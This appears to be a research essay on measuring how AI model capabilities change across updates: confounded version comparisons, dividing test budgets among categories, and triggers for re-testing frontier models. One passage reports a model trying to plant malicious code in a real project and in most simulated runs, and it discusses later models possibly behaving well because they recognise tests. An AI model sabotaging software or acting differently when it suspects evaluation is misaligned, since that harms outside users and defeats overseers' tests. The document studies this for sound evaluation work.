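Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. Anything else that differed between the test periods, such as the load on OpenAI's servers or an unannounced change at one endpoint, is therefore mixed up with the difference between versions. The permutation null doesn't account for this, because shuffling the labels also shuffles the dates.

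A general disturbance would probably push most questions the same way. It could explain part of a 1.4-point change in the average, but hardly 38 questions getting better while 22 get worse. The model itself would have to change to produce that pattern, and the endpoint monitoring described earlier suggests at most a 2 percent chance of that in two weeks on an OpenAI endpoint. But that monitoring covered older models, and GPT-5.6 Sol was a recent release. The finding that gains and losses occur together is therefore fairly safe, though the smaller changes in average score are less certain.

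Interleaving the three models day by day would have settled most of the doubt, because the gap between two versions could then be compared across days. A steady gap would come from the versions themselves, while a gap that opened on the sixth day would point to a change at an endpoint. Running GPT-5.4 again at the end would also have helped, because a new version could not have caused any "reliable changes" between its two runs. Xu and Wu randomised the order of trials within each period and published the time of every response, so anyone can still compare the first and second halves of each model's run. That would reveal a change partway through a period, but not a condition that lasted for all of it.

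An apparent difference between model versions can disappear on retesting. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reported two such differences, based on a single run of each older model. A second round of tests, fixed in advance and started about a day after the first with the same prompts and model names, reproduced only one of them.

### Open-weight models and a longer history

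*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) avoided the endpoint problem by running open-weight models on a single machine, where nobody else could change them. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions with ten trials each. Average scores rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Cacioli reports reliable changes in performance on 21 percent of the questions for Llama and 28 percent for Qwen, with gains and losses in both pairs. Scores fell in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

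Those percentages are too high as estimates of real change. Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which divides each item's change by its standard error:

$$\text{index}_i=\frac{p_{i,\text{new}}-p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

A change counts as reliable if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. But the study uses one standard error for all items in a pair of versions, and items that always pass or always fail make it small. With ten trials per version, a gap of two or more passes then counts as reliable. An item whose true pass rate stays at 50 percent shows a gap that large about half the time. The Llama figures are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 426 changed items in one place and percentages that imply 591 in another.

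Cacioli's permutation test doesn't resolve this. It seems to have swapped the version labels of whole items, keeping each item's ten trials together. This leaves the size of every gap unchanged, so the test checks only whether gains outnumber losses. If each of the 560 changed Qwen items were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the 95th percentile for either count would be about 299, which is the limit Cacioli reports. Qwen's 306 gains just exceeded that limit, and its 254 losses did not.

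Much of the change must still be real. Among the Qwen items that Cacioli counts as changed, the median shift was 90 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in ten trials. Hidden updates can't be the cause, since the weights were fixed and local. Cacioli's study has a clean comparison but uses a loose threshold and small models. Xu and Wu's study complements it with a strict threshold and frontier models, though its comparison may be confounded with time.

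They also roughly agree on what single runs miss. Cacioli compared the repeated trials for Llama with one run in which the model always chose its most probable next token. That run showed no change on 42 percent of the items the index marked as changed, and 25 percent of the changes it showed were on items the index classified as stable.

An anonymous longitudinal study that Xu and Wu describe covers a much longer period, with 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. It fitted a form of item response theory to one response per item from each model. This is a reasonable way to trace overall progress, but each model gets a single ability number. If that number rises, the predicted pass rate rises on every item, so the fitted model can't show improvement on some items and decline on others. The study acknowledges this and says that finding mixed changes requires looking at the observed flips,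 but one response per item isn't enough to separate those flips from luck.

### A changed score without a changed capability

These tests can show that scores changed, but not whether the model became more or less capable, because the scoring, the setup or the model's reaction to being tested may have changed instead.

Format accounts for nearly all of the IFBench decline between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. IFBench checks the same instructions with a strict and a loose scoring method, and the loose one ignores some surface differences in format. The strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. The number of responses that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000. Whether this is a real loss depends on how the model is used. A program that expects an exact format will break more often with the new version, but a person reading the answers would probably not notice.

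The test itself can also change. According to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 scores 82.7 percent on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench and 78.2 percent on version 2.1. A tester who ran an old model on one version and a new model on the other could mistake that 4.5-point gap for a difference between the models. The release history for *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, lists which scores remain comparable after each change to the scoring.

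An output limit that didn't affect an older model's scores can distort a newer model's. *IatroBench* (2026) measures how much medical help a model withholds from laypeople compared with physicians. GPT-4o withheld more from laypeople, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 appeared to withhold more from physicians. The reversal came from empty answers, and 99 of the 100 empty answers from the two newer models had used up the full limit of 2,048 output tokens.

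Prompts and tools can also change scores. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, partly because the later version was less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. A better prompt might have recovered some of the loss. Tools can change scores as much as an update does. R&D World lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 49.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 57.9 percent with them.

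Keeping the settings fixed doesn't fully solve this, because the same setting can have different effects on different versions. Xu and Wu set the reasoning effort to "medium" throughout, yet GPT-5.4 used an average of 7,653 output tokens on each olympiad problem, while GPT-5.5 used 3,705 and still scored higher. If a newer version does worse on a task, a tester would want to try a higher effort setting before concluding that it has lost an ability.

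When results differ between versions, the hardest cause to rule out is that a model recognised it was being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how often models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Among later Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

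This drop is clearly not noise, even without a statistical test. But the later Claude models mentioned in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. The later models may have become better behaved, or they may behave well when they suspect such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. Opus 4.8, an older model, attacked in 8 percent of runs, but it often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

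A model may also recognise a test more often than its written reasoning shows. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure based on the model's internal activity. Anthropic used it to find the share of transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and this shapes one of its choices. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

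To check whether test recognition explains a newer version's improvement, a tester could run both versions on matched scenarios that do and don't look like tests. If the newer version attacks more often in the scenarios that don't look like tests, recognition explains at least part of its improvement. Comparing only the runs in which no model voiced suspicion wouldn't be fair, because the scenarios a newer model takes as real may differ in other ways from those it doesn't.

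## How should a test budget be divided among categories?

Most capability tests cover several categories, and giving each one the same number of trials is rarely the most efficient division. The overall score is more precise if the categories where outcomes vary most get more trials. The standard formula for this is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for sample surveys. It requires an estimate of how much outcomes vary in each category, and the obvious source is the previous version of the model. If an update has changed the pass rates, using the old estimates can reduce precision by more than the formula improved it before the update.

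### Neyman allocation

Suppose a test has three categories that count equally towards the overall score. The model's pass rates are 50 percent, 10 percent and 1 percent, and the tester can afford 900 trials, each on a different item. The overall score is the weighted average of the three observed pass rates, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}=\sum_j \frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{n_j},\qquad \sigma_j^2=p_j(1-p_j)$$

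Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of category *j* (one third each), *n<sub>j</sub>* is its number of trials, and σ<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of a single outcome (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three categories).

One more trial in category *j* lowers this variance by

$$\frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{n_j(n_j+1)}$$

With 300 trials in each category, an extra trial in the first category lowers the variance 25 times as much as an extra trial in the third. The tester should therefore move trials from the third category to the first until an extra trial is worth the same everywhere. Ignoring the small difference between *n<sub>j</sub>* and *n<sub>j</sub>*+1, this happens when *w<sub>j</sub>*σ<sub>j</sub>/*n<sub>j</sub>* is equal across categories, which gives Neyman's formula for a total of *n* trials:

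$$n_j=n\,\frac{w_j\sigma_j}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}$$

In the example, the three categories get about 500, 300 and 100 trials. This lowers the standard error of the overall score to 1.00 points, from 1.14 with an equal split. An equal split would need about 1,170 trials to match that. The tester has to average the three category pass rates, which gives about 20 percent. Pooling all 900 trials would give 31 percent, because most of them come from the easiest category.

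The formula saves little unless the standard deviations differ a lot. For two equally weighted categories with pass rates of 50 and 20 percent, the saving is about 1 percent. Large savings come from categories with pass rates near 0 or 100 percent.

Category weights can matter more than standard deviations when a test budget is divided. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking only 200 of them. The groups had very different sizes. Splitting the 200 checks equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points, while splitting them in proportion to group size gave 2.46. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, which a real tester wouldn't know, gave 2.41. A proportional split is therefore the safe default when categories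 have unequal weights.

### What an update does to the division

Suppose an update raises the pass rate in the third category from 1 to 30 percent. The standard deviation in that category rises from 0.1 to 0.46. If the tester keeps the old division of 500, 300 and 100, the standard error of the overall score is 1.80 points, compared with 1.43 for an equal split, and the variance is 58 percent higher.

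The best division for the new model is about 358, 215 and 328, but it would beat an equal split by only 4 percent. The old division still gives an unbiased overall score, because the tester averages category pass rates measured on the new model. But its estimate of the third category's pass rate is much less precise than it could be, with a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 2.6.

When Neyman allocation is based on the old model's results, the category that changed most in the new model is likely to often have the fewest trials. The method gives the fewest trials to categories that the old model almost always failed or almost always passed, and pass rates in those categories also have the most room to change. Tests of dangerous capabilities often start with pass rates near zero, so a new capability would tend to appear in the categories with the fewest trials.

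### Correlated items and unequal costs

If trials in a category share items or come from families of similar items, the design effect inflates the variance of that category's score. If trials also differ in cost, the formula becomes

$$n_j\propto w_j\sigma_j\sqrt{\frac{D_j}{c_j}}$$

where *D<sub>j</sub>* is the design effect and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the cost of one trial. In the example, a design effect of 4 in the second category would change the division from 500, 300 and 100 to 375, 450 and 75. This assumes that the tester adds trials by adding new items and keeps the number of repeats per item the same. If the tester can only repeat a fixed set of items, σ<sub>j</sub> should measure only the variation within items.

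Now suppose there is no design effect, but a trial in the first category costs four times as much as one in the others. With enough money for 900 of the cheaper trials, the tester should run about 161, 193 and 64 trials in the three categories, respectively. The first category then has fewer trials than the second but still takes 71 percent of the money.

The same square root appears in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which studies how many answers a model gives before an unsafe one. In that paper, a prompt's chance of being included falls with the square root of its expected cost. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) covers the case where several AI judges have known costs but unknown variances.

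### Estimating the variances with a pilot

A tester who doesn't trust the old pass rates can run a pilot, a small first round with trials in every category, and put the estimated standard deviations into the formula. This can go wrong when a category has few successes. If the pass rate is 1 percent, there is a 74 percent chance that all of 30 pilot trials will fail. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives that category no further trials.

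Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that a small pilot can be worse than none. They studied experiments that divide participants between a treatment group and a control group, rather than trials among categories. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, an equal split was more precise than one based on the pilot whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrowed to 0.81–1.23. The problem is worse when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Pass/fail outcomes with a pass rate of 1 percent are heavy-tailed in this sense, so small pilots are especially unsuitable for safety tests.

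*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) compares several rules for dividing a sample among groups, using simulations based on four field experiments in economics. With a pilot of 30, allocating the main round by the pilot's estimated standard deviations had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because it sometimes left a group with no main-round observations. In a design with several subgroups, this rule's variance was 72 percent above the best possible, compared with only 5.6 percent above when the pilot was ignored.

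Yamin's alternative departs from the default split only as far as the pilot data support. It calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and chooses the division with the smallest worst-case loss over those intervals. For two groups, this means applying Neyman's formula to the midpoint of each interval. For three categories, using midpoints only approximates the rule. If the pilot has 15, 3 and 0 successes in 30 trials each, the midpoints are about 0.48, 0.29 and 0.16, and the third category gets 17 percent of the trials instead of none. In Yamin's simulations, the average loss never exceeded the default split's by more than 0.09 percentage points.

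Yamin also suggests using about *n*<sup>2/3</sup> of the *n* total observations as a pilot, or 100 out of 1,000. With 900 trials, the pilot would have about 93, or 31 in each of three categories.

Combining the pilot with the main round can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results determine how many trials follow. Suppose a category has a pass rate of 10 percent, and the tester runs one more trial if the first ten all fail and 290 more otherwise. A pilot with no passes then makes up almost all of the data, while a pilot with at least one pass makes up only a thirtieth of it. If the tester pools all the trials, the estimated pass rate will average about 7 percent instead of 10. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot items as known and using only the second round to estimate the remaining items. Their pilot has ten trials per group, and they add half a success and half a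 failure to each group so that no estimated standard deviation is zero.

In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead fix the pilot's weight in the final score before the test begins. They use Neyman's formula to divide repeats among items, not categories. Every item gets a short pilot. A hierarchical model then estimates each item's variance partly from the other items' results, so an item that failed all its pilot trials still has a positive estimated variance.

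To test the method, Shen and colleagues collected 1,024 answers per question from six open-weight Qwen models, then calculated how precise the results would have been under each division of the budget. Across 107 combinations of a model and a group of questions, the hierarchical method's variance averaged 13 percent below that of an equal split with eight trials per item and 34 percent below with 64. A tester who knew the true pass rates could have cut the variance by about 60 percent. Using the pilot's estimates directly, without the hierarchical model, cut it by only 5.7 to 8.5 percent, even though the team chose the pilot size for that method with hindsight. The hierarchical method did worse than an equal split in one combination, where its variance was at most 2.4 percent higher.

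These savings apply to benchmark accuracy, since extra repeats add no new items. With eight trials per item, waiting for the pilot took longer than reaching the same precision by running more trials divided equally among items. With 16 or more, the method was faster. Noisy items also tended to need more computation per trial, so the same total number of trials used 2 to 6 percent more computation.

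### Thompson sampling

A tester can also update the division after every trial. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, draws one value at random from each range, and acts as if the drawn values were true. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply this to the standard deviations. After a few starting trials in each category, the method repeats these steps:

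1. Draw a plausible variance for each category, given its results so far.
2. Calculate how much one more trial in each category would reduce the variance of the overall score if the drawn variances were correct.
3. Run the next trial in the category with the largest reduction, then update its range.

A category with few trials has a wide range of plausible variances, so a draw from that range is sometimes large and the category gets another trial. A rule that uses only the best estimate stops testing a category once its estimated variance is zero, so it can't correct an estimate that was too low.

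Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2 to 35 percent. The method's squared error stayed within about 15 percent of the best possible, while an equal split's error was 36 to 49 percent above it. A pilot followed by the plain formula was 4 to 38 times worse than the best possible, depending on the budget. Larger budgets didn't help, because the formula continued to neglect the same groups while the error under the ideal division kept falling.

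They also replayed a text classifier's errors on online comments, grouped by the classifier's confidence. TS-Neyman had 7 to 14 percent lower squared error than an equal split. The classifier wasn't a large language model, but Shen and colleagues adapted TS-Neyman to their Qwen results. TS-Neyman came within 2 percentage points of their own method's average variance, although they chose its settings with hindsight. It also needs each result before it can choose the next trial, which is a serious drawback when one agent task can take hours.

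### Cheap proxy signals

A cheaper model can show where outcomes are likely to vary before the tester runs the expensive one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, ask a smaller model each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. They use the smaller model's average agreement with itself in a group, *a<sub>j</sub>*, as a stand-in for the larger model's pass rate:

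$$n_j\propto N_j\left(\sqrt{a_j(1-a_j)}+0.75\right)$$

Here *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of questions in the group. The added 0.75 keeps a group from getting almost no trials when the smaller model always agrees with itself. Every group also gets at least one trial.

On four benchmarks, the method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labelled answers than random sampling (23 percent on average) to reach the same squared error. For example, with GPT-5.4 nano as the cheap model for GPT-5.4, 22 labelled answers on GPQA-Diamond gave the same error as 30 from random sampling. In a more detailed comparison on another benchmark, about half the improvement came from sorting the questions into groups and half from dividing the trials unevenly.

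The method works only if the same questions are difficult for both models. An update can change this by giving the larger model a skill that the smaller one lacks, since the smaller model's answers won't reflect the change. The estimate then becomes less precise, but it remains unbiased because the trials within each group are a random sample.

### The best division depends on the aim

Neyman allocation minimises the error of one average. The same 900 trials should go to very different places if the tester has another aim:

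| Aim | Trials in proportion to | Trials at 50%, 10% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Precise overall average | Weight × standard deviation | 500, 300, 100 |
| Same error in points in every category | Variance | 643, 232, 25 |
| Similar chance of detecting a 5-point rise in any category | Trials needed to detect it | 590, 240, 70 |
| Same error relative to each pass rate | (1−*p*)/*p* | 8, 74, 818 |
| Find the category with the highest pass rate | No fixed ratio: start equally, then favour close contenders | About 30 each |

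*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) derives the rule for equal error in points. In the paper, an AI judge scores answers repeatedly, and the goal is to minimize the largest error on any one answer. The method gives the next judgment to the answer with the largest score variance divided by its number of judgments so far. It needed almost half as many judgments as the closest practical alternative.

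For the third aim, the tester has roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a 5-point rise in each category, if they know the old pass rates exactly and accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate in each. But in the third category, a 5-point rise means the model succeeds six times as often, so smaller rises can matter too. The tester would detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent there only about 35 percent of the time with 100 trials, but 80 percent of the time with 300.

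Minimising average error suits safety tests poorly. If the third category's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the overall average rises by only 0.3 points, well within its standard error, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts rises from 10 to 63 percent. Neyman allocation also gives a category fewer trials the rarer its successes are. If the planner expects a pass rate of 0.1 percent, the third category gets 34 of the 900 trials. Even if its true rate is 1 percent, there is a 71 percent chance that all 34 trials will fail, and the upper bound on the pass rate would then still be 8 percent.

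A tester can partly correct this by giving severe categories more weight. If the third category counts ten times as much as each of the others, its share rises from 100 trials to about 500. This gives a precise estimate of the severity-weighted average but may not rule out a rare success. To do that, the tester should calculate how many trials the severe category needs for the required bound, set those aside, and use Neyman's formula to divide only the rest.

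Finding serious failures calls for a different division of the test budget. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent on 70 airline scenarios. They scored each failure from 1 for a harmless lookup to 5 for an irreversible action, and used Thompson sampling to try to maximize the total score. With 50 trials, their method reached 86 percent of the highest possible total, compared with 25 percent for an equal split. A simpler rule, which mostly picked the scenario with the highest observed failure rate times severity, reached 82 percent. The advantage over an equal split disappeared as the budget approached the full set of recorded trials.

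That total includes repeated failures in the same scenario, so a tester could score well by triggering one serious fault many times. Someone who wants to know how many different things can go wrong should count each fault once. The tester also can't pool the concentrated trials into an overall failure rate, because they mostly come from scenarios that fail often.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is closer to that aim. It starts with a few trials per prompt, then spends the rest on prompts where the first trials may have missed a failure. *CART* (2026), a method for provoking harmful behaviour, first scans every risk category, then uses Thompson sampling to choose where to look further.

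### Using old results after an update

A tester can use old results to decide how to divide new trials among categories without counting those results in the new score. If the old results are misleading, the new score is less precise, but it still describes the new model. None of the 2026 experiments above tested a division planned on one version of a model and used on its successor, so the evidence for the methods below is indirect.

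| Method | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discount old results | The new model resembles the old one about as closely as the discount implies | Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used weak prior evidence on one GPT-4o agent, but not from an older version |
| Set a minimum per category | The minimum is large enough to reveal a change that matters | Liu and colleagues used a small minimum and an offset on Qwen and GPT models |
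| Run a fresh pilot | The pilot is large enough, and the model doesn't change after it | Shen and colleagues tested pilots on six Qwen models; the warnings about small pilots come mainly from economics |
| Use a bandit method that forgets | Pass rates change slowly or rarely compared with the method's memory | General statistical theory, not tests on updated AI models |

Discounting counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old model passed 3 of 300 trials in the third category and the updated model passes 9 of 30. Full pooling gives 12 of 330 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.19, far below the true 0.46. If each old trial counts as a tenth of a new one, the total is 9.3 of 60 and the estimate is 0.36. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use a similar approach. They predict each scenario's failure rate from features such as whether it involves a payment, then count the prediction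 as two extra trials, so real results quickly outweigh it.

The score can also include predictions from old results, corrected with random items as described earlier. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, give such predictions an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when they don't match the new results. Their method found the best of many models with up to 46 percent fewer trials than a standard search. Finding the worst of many categories is a statistically similar problem.

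A minimum number of trials per category protects against a change that nobody predicted. Morikawa and colleagues recommend one because a division that targets only the average can neglect groups that matter for safety. In the three-category example, the protection costs part of the saving:

| Division | Trials | Variance against an equal split, before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
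| Neyman, old pass rates | 500, 300, 100 | −23% | +58% |
| Minimum of 200 per severe category | 438, 262, 200 | −17% | +7% |
| Neyman with Liu and colleagues' offset | 357, 300, 243 | −11% | +2% |
| Minimum of 300 per severe category | 375, 225, 300 | −6% | −4% |

Only the third category is severe in this example. The offset calculation assumes that the cheap model's standard deviations match the old model's. Reserving 300 trials gives a lower variance than an equal split both before and after the update, but that depends on which category changed. If the second category's pass rate had risen to 50 percent instead, the same division would have had about 7 percent more variance than an equal split.

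A fresh pilot makes the fewest assumptions about the old model. With 31 trials per category, the tester would expect about nine successes in the third category after the update, so the jump to 30 percent would be obvious. A rise from 1 to 5 percent would be much easier to miss, because there would be about a 20 percent chance that all 31 trials fail. The pilot is therefore more useful when combined with a minimum number of trials for each category.

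Bandit methods choose each trial based on the results so far. Thompson sampling, one such method, ordinarily weights all results equally. Versions designed for changing pass rates either use only the most recent results or multiply all earlier counts by a number such as 0.99 after every trial, which gives a memory of about 100 trials. As the evidence for a rarely tested category fades, the range of plausible pass rates widens and the method eventually tests that category again. A shorter memory makes the method react faster to a model update, but it also spends more trials re-estimating pass rates that haven't changed.

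When the tester knows the date of an update, a fresh pilot is better than gradual forgetting, since the old results lose their value all at once. Forgetting is more useful for continuously monitoring an endpoint that may change without notice, though even then it only affects how the next trials are divided among categories.

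## Which tests do evaluators rerun after an update?

A full assessment of a dangerous capability is usually too slow and expensive to repeat for every snapshot, so developers repeat short automated tests often and save the full assessment for updates that meet some trigger. For other updates, they argue that the new version is close enough to one they have already tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one kind of full assessment, in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model so that testers can measure how much the model helps.

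### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations of training) is presumed to be one of these. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

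California's law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to the California Legislature's analysis, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

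Companies' own policies add further triggers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records those in Anthropic's policy as of November 2025.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Points the developer chooses, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a development stage or wider user access | Lighter tests, which can be automated |
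| EU Code | Release, or grounds for updating the report to the EU's AI Office | Full risk assessment |
| SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Published report summarising risk assessments and results |
| SB 53 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, sent to the state |
| Anthropic's policy, November 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | Comprehensive evaluation |

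Neither set of public rules lists the tests to rerun after an update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU process applies before a "significant update", but the developer must first decide whether an update is significant. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also lets developers keep any parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Poor results in the lighter tests, or a serious incident, can lead to a deeper assessment.

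Deciding whether to rerun tests is easier when a new name marks the model as a new version, as with GPT-6.1 Sol. It is harder to say whether GPT-6 Sol was "substantially modified" when OpenAI fixed its image handling without changing the name.

### Training compute

A compute threshold is attractive because the developer can calculate it before training ends, without running any tests. However, better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute.

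In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures on the progress of Anthropic's pretraining, the first stage of training, after OpenAI had done the same. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his argument that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure.

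According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes training after pretraining. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Even so, a rule based only on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have missed several models that evaluators had good reason to test.

IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish makes the same criticism and says the company has been proposing a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. That would cover more Claude models, but the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter warned in 2025 that 10<sup>25</sup> might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier. Algorithms are improving so quickly that any fixed threshold will probably soon be out of date.

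A relative trigger works better. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a training run with the same FLOP as the last one but four times the efficiency would meet Anthropic's 2025 trigger. But the developer has to estimate that efficiency, and the estimate can leave out gains from later training. Raw pretraining compute can even fall between generations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

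### Pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and a developer can measure it before any further training. It doesn't reflect what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

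Kaplan compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The OpenAI models in his comparison show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss trigger set at 0.89 would have required a full test of GPT-4.5 but not of o3, even though o3 is more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that loss does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

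Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. To make a capability score look worse, the developer would have to weaken its product or report a false score. He would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

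### Elapsed time

Rerunning tests on a fixed schedule catches changes that triggers based on compute and loss miss, but the right time between runs depends on how fast models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outside testers don't normally see. Its main estimate, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

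At twice the speed, six months brings as much progress as a year did before. At the low and high ends of METR's interval, six months brings about 8 and 18 months' worth. To keep the same amount of progress between tests, a developer would have to shorten a six-month schedule to three months, or to between two and four and a half months across METR's interval.

The AECI scores also suggest acceleration. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025, and Anthropic's unreleased internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026. This probably exaggerates the acceleration, since it compares internal models with released ones and uses only a few scores. METR's estimate is more careful, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

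The pace of progress has also changed before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. A fixed interval between tests would therefore need regular review, even if it was suitable when it was set.

Any rule tied to release can also miss internal models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had three unreleased models with AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. The strongest of the three was already in use inside the company. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover internal use, and the Code's lighter tests apply throughout development. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedding outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, who could test such models before release.

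### Measured capability

A trigger based on measured capability comes closest to what evaluators care about, but the measurement is noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. A rule requiring full testing after every doubling would only just have applied. But the interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours. On that interval alone, METR couldn't rule out the possibility of no improvement.

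For a safety test, it makes sense to compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, so that uncertainty leads to more testing. The amount of extra testing grows as existing tests run out of hard tasks and the intervals widen. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

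The triggers work best together, with a full test whenever any one applies. A change of tools or token budget may raise the pass rate without changing training compute or loss. A long series of small updates may never include a "substantial" one, but a time-based trigger will eventually require a test.

### Repeated tests and arguments from earlier models

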